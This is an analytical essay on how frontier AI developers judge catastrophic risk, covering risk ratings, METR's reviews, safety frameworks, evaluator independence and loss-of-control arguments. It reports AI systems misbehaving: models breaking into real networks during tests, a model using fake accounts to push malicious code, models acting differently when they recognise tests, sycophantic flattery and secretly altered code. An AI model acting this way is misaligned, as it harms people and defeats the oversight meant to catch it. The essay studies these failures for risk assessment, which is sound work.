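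It's harder to tell whether the rating for automated research changed. ai.rud.is describes it as staying at "low", but February's summary put it at "very low". The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic used both phrases for this risk in the same section of the February report. The experts on the Boston embankment had a similar problem with the words "minimum" and "maximum".

Verbal ratings are also difficult to combine. In August, Anthropic supported its claim that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" with four lines of argument, one of them based on experience with earlier models. Two of the arguments suggested that such misalignment was "unlikely" and two that it was "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and "somewhat unlikely" means one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. For someone who started with even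 odds and treated the four arguments as independent, the combined odds would be

$\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{64}$,

which is a probability of about 1.5 percent. But if all four arguments depended on the same mistaken assumption, the answer might be no better than 20 percent. Readers need to know how far the arguments overlap, much as nuclear engineers need to know whether control rods fail independently.

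METR published its first review of the August report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

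An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic would then need stronger evidence from safeguards and training, the areas where METR found the report least convincing.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, so it is less useful if the developer is late to recognize that a model has crossed it.

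Much of the evidence concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

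Nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR published a separate study of Anthropic's progress up to October, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main calculation, from benchmark scores, gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of those scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9.

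Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff gave a very different figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both estimates could be true, because a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### How OpenAI and Google decide

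Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

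Some of OpenAI's thresholds are numerical. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI also defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such harm. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so people still have to judge what is sufficient.

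OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly announces the change and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Learned Hand's opinion about the tugboats' missing radios shows why a court might not accept a competitor's practice as an excuse.

Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests for early signs that a model is approaching what it calls critical capability levels. If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. For the more advanced levels of automated AI research, the company also expects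 a review before large-scale internal use.

The three procedures are fairly similar. In each, the company chooses the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic regularly publishes a rating of its overall risk, while the other two companies' frameworks focus on whether particular models need more protection.

### Why developers prefer judgment to probabilities

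Anthropic's main argument is that nobody knows the probabilities. In February, it wrote that the probabilities for automated research were hard to assess and that it had not agreed internally on a specific likelihood. If experts gave a figure anyway, people might trust it too much, as they did the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. Anthropic already uses experts to assess biological risks, and it expects to depend more on expert judgment as models approach the maximum scores on its tests.

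This is a good argument against publishing a single precise figure, but not against publishing a range. If Anthropic's experts put a risk anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000 per year, the range would show readers how much the experts disagreed, while "very low" could describe either number.

The company already uses some probabilities in its reasoning. In February it said it prioritized forms of sabotage that could, for example, raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. Readers can learn little about the danger from a relative increase unless they know the starting likelihood. A 50 percent increase would add one in 2,000 if the starting likelihood was one in 1,000, but one in 20 if it was one in ten.

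Developers also want freedom to change their rules as they learn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

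Some flexibility is reasonable because a company may find that it set a threshold in the wrong place. In one trial, Anthropic measured how many critical errors biology experts made when planning a difficult procedure with a model's help. It had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, so a model had to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning. The experts in the trial averaged 6.6 errors, so the change didn't affect the result.

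The new figure may well be more realistic, but NASA's engineers also had technical reasons each time they accepted more damage to the Shuttle's O-rings. Peck's method rules out revising limits after seeing the results. A developer that can revise them has to rely much more on its own restraint.

### Who chooses how much risk is acceptable

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to developers making this choice. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation. Governments have not agreed on risk tolerances for AI, so technologists in companies and AI safety organizations have set their own. Khlaaf and Myers West think claims about an arms race and speculative existential risks have distorted those tolerances.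 They want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the standards that already apply there.

Anthropic's February report supports their complaint about who decides. The company concluded that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business as a leading developer let it do potentially beneficial things, such as making safety practices more practical and informing the world about AI. The benefits may outweigh the risks, but the company was judging the value of its own existence on behalf of people who had no part in the decision, and it stood to gain from a favorable answer.

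Developers can argue that they have to use some standard and that governments have none to offer. This justifies a company in setting a provisional standard, but it also gives the company a reason to state clearly how much risk it has accepted, so that a legislature could disagree. Existing standards for military and industrial systems would help only partly, because most were written for machines with a defined job, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

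*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the concern that capability thresholds are often used in place of risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Risk also depends on who uses the model, how well the safeguards work and how much damage a failure would cause. If a company gives the same model first to 100 vetted researchers and then to 100 million customers, its capabilities stay the same, but the chance that someone misuses it rises sharply.

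A model below a capability threshold can still be dangerous, as METR pointed out about automated research, so staying below one does not prove that the risk is acceptable. A model above a threshold may also be safe enough if it has good safeguards. Thresholds are still useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely, because a test score is easier to obtain than a probability of disaster.

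### What outsiders can check

METR's access to Anthropic has grown considerably. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's February review and the one published on 20 October, but it didn't do so or redact anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can still require some redactions, and METR may state publicly whether it considers them justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

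Anthropic thinks evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate, but critics want more than that. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the announcement that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees.

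METR's study of Anthropic's progress shows the strengths and limits of the arrangement. The team spent more than eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

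In the Indian pollution experiment, auditors became more truthful when factories no longer chose or paid them. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. A public body could assign them instead and guarantee that those who publish unwelcome findings can return for later evaluations.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

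Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sound, because helping competitors to move faster could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect its business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular one serves. Lewis and colleagues found the arbitrary average in the *Reactor Safety Study* because they could examine the calculation. If METR made a similar mistake with redacted figures, an independent reader would be unlikely to find it.

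The European Union gives a public body a larger role. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers for each major danger, explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable on that basis. They must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add risk estimates, so the code largely lets companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk.

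The code also requires a safety margin. Companies have to allow for abilities that may improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that may work less well than expected. They should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin or a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company proposes its own criteria and justifies them to the EU's AI Office.

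Companies must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They must send the AI Office a report on the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The office can therefore examine evidence that a company withholds from the public, and unlike METR, it doesn't need the company's invitation.

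## Whether frontier AI has the experience that engineering judgment needs

Even a regulator that can read all of a developer's evidence has to decide how far to trust the people who interpreted it, which depends partly on what they have had a chance to learn. In some ways they have more to learn from than any bridge engineer, because over a billion people use AI. If those users had a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-million fault would occur a thousand times a day, and some of the people affected would complain. Successive models also resemble each other, so lessons from one may apply to the next, as Downer thinks they do with airliners.

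Developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may have abilities that the old one lacked. Nobody can learn about catastrophes by trial and error, either. Developers could therefore learn a great deal about some dangers from a model's record of use, but very little about others.

### The argument from earlier models

In February 2026 Anthropic used its experience with earlier models to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. People had used the earlier models so widely, sometimes for fairly high-stakes work, that Anthropic thought it would probably have seen warning signs if one of them had been consistently pursuing such goals, and it had seen none. It expected the same of Opus 4.6 because the model was similar to its predecessor in training and abilities.

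The company admitted that it couldn't use this argument to declare all its future models safe. The argument works only if the earlier model had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs when people looked hard for them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gave the argument less weight because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. In August, Anthropic used the argument again as one of its four reasons for thinking severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. Its most capable model by then was Model 2, which it used only internally. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was a smaller jump than Mythos Preview had been, which makes experience with its predecessors more relevant.

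Experiments give the argument some support. Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and found that small changes to normal training didn't readily produce consistent or well-hidden bad goals. In one case they used heavy-handed methods to give a model a secret objective, then needed further training to stop the model from revealing it. But most of the experiments used much weaker models, and in April the company said this significantly limited its confidence that the findings applied to Mythos Preview.

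How much a clean record proves depends on whether a problem would have shown up in it. If $d$ is the chance that people would have noticed a model's dangerous goals, then

$\text{odds after a clean record} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - d)$.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Anthropic's training produces such goals. If people would have noticed the goals 90 percent of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the models could hide their goals well enough that people would have noticed only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 17 percent. Ten clean models would be little more evidence than one if all ten could hide their goals in the same way. Anthropic's argument therefore relies on its separate claim that its models are poor at acting covertly. Mowshowitz notes that the company accepts that many of its other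 claims would fail if this one were false.

A record can also look clean because nobody has checked it properly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that a fourth incident came to light in August. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February and argued that it had seen no warning signs, it didn't know about this break-in.

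The break-in is a reason to doubt how much Anthropic would notice. It isn't good evidence of a hidden goal, because the model was doing roughly what it was told to do in the test. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is much better evidence than a lack of complaints. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage of the search, so even this evidence depends partly on trusting the model.

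### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

People who work with models every day may notice things they can't fully explain, as the nuclear weapons designers did. OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time with each new model before launch, and informally calls these tests "vibe checks". In April 2025 some of these staff felt that an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, was slightly off.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision that followed. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people. The update had generally done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers' doubts and began the launch on 24 April. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI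 could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It thought the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI concluded that its testers had noticed something its measurements missed. It promised to block future launches based on such judgments if necessary, even when the numbers looked good. The episode is decent evidence that AI developers have some tacit skill, but the testers didn't identify the danger, which was sycophancy. None of them explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

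It's also easy to remember the one hunch that came true. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70 percent of the faulty updates and 30 percent of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

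$\dfrac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21$,

which may justify another week of testing but probably not cancelling the update. OpenAI could estimate the true rates by recording its testers' opinions before every launch. It had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it would need to combine records from many models.

### Models that notice a test

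A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas a bridge carries the same load whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested. Anthropic found that this moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly its willingness to help with harmful requests, but did not think it had hidden any important problem.

A British test of Mythos 5 led to a disagreement that bears on whether AI developers are learning from experience. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to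 press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Better training would mean that developers are learning from their mistakes, but if the models detected the test, their better results are a reason to trust such tests less.

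Engineers in other fields rely less on tests of the finished product. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. They criticize much of the research on AI safety cases for defending a finished model on the grounds that its developer found nothing wrong. Developers do take some precautions earlier. For example, Anthropic screened the tasks it used to train Mythos Preview and fixed many problems, but it found others only after training on the affected tasks.

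### Yudkowsky and Soares's engineering argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the case against experience furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow an AI by training it instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they can't reliably choose its goals or find out what they are.
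2. They can gain experience only with AIs that are too weak to overpower humanity.
3. An AI that is strong enough will have options the weaker ones never had, so methods that controlled the weaker ones may fail.
4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

The methods therefore have to work the first time it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this problem to three difficult kinds of engineering. Engineers can't retrieve a space probe to repair it, and they have lost several to small errors. A nuclear reaction can speed up faster than its operators can respond. In computer security, attackers search for unusual cases that the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI would combine all these difficulties, and that its developers understand it far less well than engineers understand probes or reactors. They want governments to halt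 the development of superhuman AI worldwide.

The best reply is to dispute the third step. If abilities grow gradually and developers use each model widely before they train the next, the first dangerous model will resemble one that people have already studied. Its first attempts to escape control may be clumsy, and people could use other models of similar ability to help catch them. Engineers have also succeeded at things they could rehearse only in part. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 orbited the Moon and practised almost everything except the landing, and Apollo 11 landed two months later.

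But NASA had a mature theory of orbits, and it could rely on the Moon to behave the same way in a rehearsal as in the real mission. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, which can behave differently when they are being tested. Abilities also don't always grow in small steps. Mowshowitz estimates that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was equivalent to several release cycles of progress.

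Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident of disaster than their comparisons justify, since many space probes work and most reactors have never melted down. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also regards important parts of their case as open. But their argument weakens the case for relying on experience even if they can't prove that disaster is certain. Someone who gives them a 5 percent chance of being right can't lower that estimate much by pointing to years of success with weaker models, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict that success too.

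Some people who build the models share part of this worry. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Barrett and colleagues used the book as a hard case for their method of checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. They found that people could still set out the argument and its simplifications, but had to support it with theory because they couldn't measure a system that didn't exist. They added that knowing people can't understand a very advanced AI may be useful, since a decision-maker could take that into account.

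### How well AI practitioners have predicted AI

Researchers have formally tested few of AI practitioners' predictions, and practitioners have mostly done poorly. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and they felt faster with it, but they were slower. Outside machine-learning researchers and economists were further off, predicting savings of 38 and 39 percent respectively. The programmers had years of practice, but they had never had accurate feedback on how long the same kind of work took with and without AI.

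In a second trial, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The programmers' belief that AI saved them time may therefore have become true by then, but that doesn't make it a good judgment of their work in early 2025.

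Developers can also underestimate what AI can do. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, in which case Anthropic may have made this mistake. For safety, underestimating AI is worse than overestimating it, because a model may gain a dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready.

Researchers have also failed to foresee how training would change a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did this about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results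 would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

Developers learned from this. By April 2026, Anthropic listed emergent misalignment among the ordinary ways training could go wrong and monitored its training for signs of it. Like the engineers who learned about wind and metal fatigue, developers had to see the failure first.

A better theory might let developers predict such effects. Researchers can partly examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic found the results for its recent models reassuring, but in April it said it had done a limited amount of this work.

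### Five conditions and three kinds of harm

The cases in earlier sections suggest that engineers' judgment is most reliable under five conditions: designs change slowly, feedback is frequent, people survive the failures, the profession shares records of them, and experiments have confirmed the theory. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of harm. Everyday errors include false or flattering answers. Misuse means people use a model to hurt others. Loss of control means a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it.

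| Condition | Everyday errors | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Partly met | Barely met | Barely met |
| Frequent feedback | Mostly met | Partly met | Barely met |
| Survivable failures | Mostly met | Partly met | Met only for early failures |
| Shared failure records | Partly met | Barely met | Partly met |
| Tested theory | Barely met | Partly met | Barely met |

Models change quickly, but people keep asking for many of the same things, such as help with an email or a medical question. Developers can therefore reuse the old model's tests for everyday errors on a new one and compare the results. Misuse is less stable because attackers change their methods once a safeguard blocks them, and each new ability may give them new options. For loss of control, the change in design can itself increase the risk, since a more capable model may also be better at getting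 around the people who supervise it.

Users give developers plenty of feedback on everyday errors, and OpenAI needed only a few days to recognize the problem with GPT-4o. Slow harms, such as emotional dependence, are harder to see. Developers' experience of misuse includes many attempts at fraud but few if any serious attempts to make a biological weapon, and someone who succeeded would try to hide it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap Anthropic found in its safeguards. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but said that finding it made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. For loss of control, developers depend largely on simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe some in which models secretly changed code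 and helped users commit fraud. These are useful warnings, but a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently elsewhere.

A company can usually correct an everyday error, though a bad answer about suicide or medicine can lead to a death, and one faulty update reaches millions of people at once. Society can survive most fraud and hacking and learn from it, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could respond. Early failures of control are also survivable, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests were, but developers by definition could not correct a complete loss of control.

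Public records of AI failures are uneven, though some companies publish good accounts of everyday errors, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The OECD, an international organization of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is an AI-generated summary based on an article about the company's risk report, and an engineer would learn little from it about what failed. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about misuse, because a detailed account of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next attacker. They are getting better at sharing information about loss of control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents inside the companies, but their participation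 was voluntary and they could stop.

OpenAI had no tested theory to predict that several harmless-looking changes would together make a model sycophantic. Theory is more useful against misuse, because biologists and security specialists understand many of the steps an attacker would need to take, even if nobody can predict every prompt that will defeat a safeguard. Developers have hypotheses about why a model might resist control, but they can't yet use the way they trained it to calculate how likely this is.

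A developer may therefore have good judgment about flattery but poor judgment about loss of control. The weather forecasters were excellent at predicting rain but much worse at unfamiliar forecasts, so a developer's skill in judging flattery may not carry over to loss of control.

### AI as a profession

Davis thought the public decides whether to trust a discipline and then lets the discipline identify its competent members. AI developers have a huge research literature, but they don't need a licence and have no common design code comparable to ASME's. Companies also keep much of their practical knowledge to themselves because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Researchers who change jobs probably spread some of it, as the visitors to laser laboratories did, but the profession as a whole may still learn more slowly than its best-informed members.

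Incident reporting could help most with shared records. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Signatories of the EU's code of practice have already agreed to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A wider system could also collect confidential reports of near misses, as aviation does. Each report should give the number of trials as well as the number of failures. AISI's figure of 9 in 43 is informative because it includes both. NASA's engineers missed the effect of cold on the O-rings when they left out the flights without O-ring damage. Reports should also record how long the developer took to notice the incident, which was about seven months for the January break-in.

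An independent body should investigate the serious cases and make its own finding about the cause, as the NTSB does in aviation, because a company's first explanation may be too favorable to the company. Mowshowitz says Nathan Calvin complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

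Licensing could apply to the people who approve models or to the companies that train them. A personal licence would give an employee a stronger reason to refuse to sign a misleading safety report. But examiners need an accepted body of knowledge to test applicants on, and AI has one only for narrower tasks, such as isolating a test from the internet. Barrett and colleagues suggest that each decision-maker write down what they do and don't understand about a system. Assessors would then test whether the person can explain the safety argument, predict the effects of a change, and revise the argument in response. This could expose executives who sign AI-written documents they don't understand, though the researchers haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. A company licence would let a regulator demand evidence before training or release, but the regulator would share the company's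 lack of experience.

Slower releases would give people more time to find problems before the next model arrives. If using a model reveals a certain kind of serious fault once every four months on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is 39 percent in two months and 95 percent in a year. The extra time is useful only if people look for faults and the next model is similar enough for the lessons to apply. Delaying public release would also do little to help with a model like Model 2, which Anthropic used internally without planning to release. To gain experience with such a model before relying on it, a developer would have to limit its own staff's use as well, perhaps by starting with tasks where mistakes are easy to detect and reverse.
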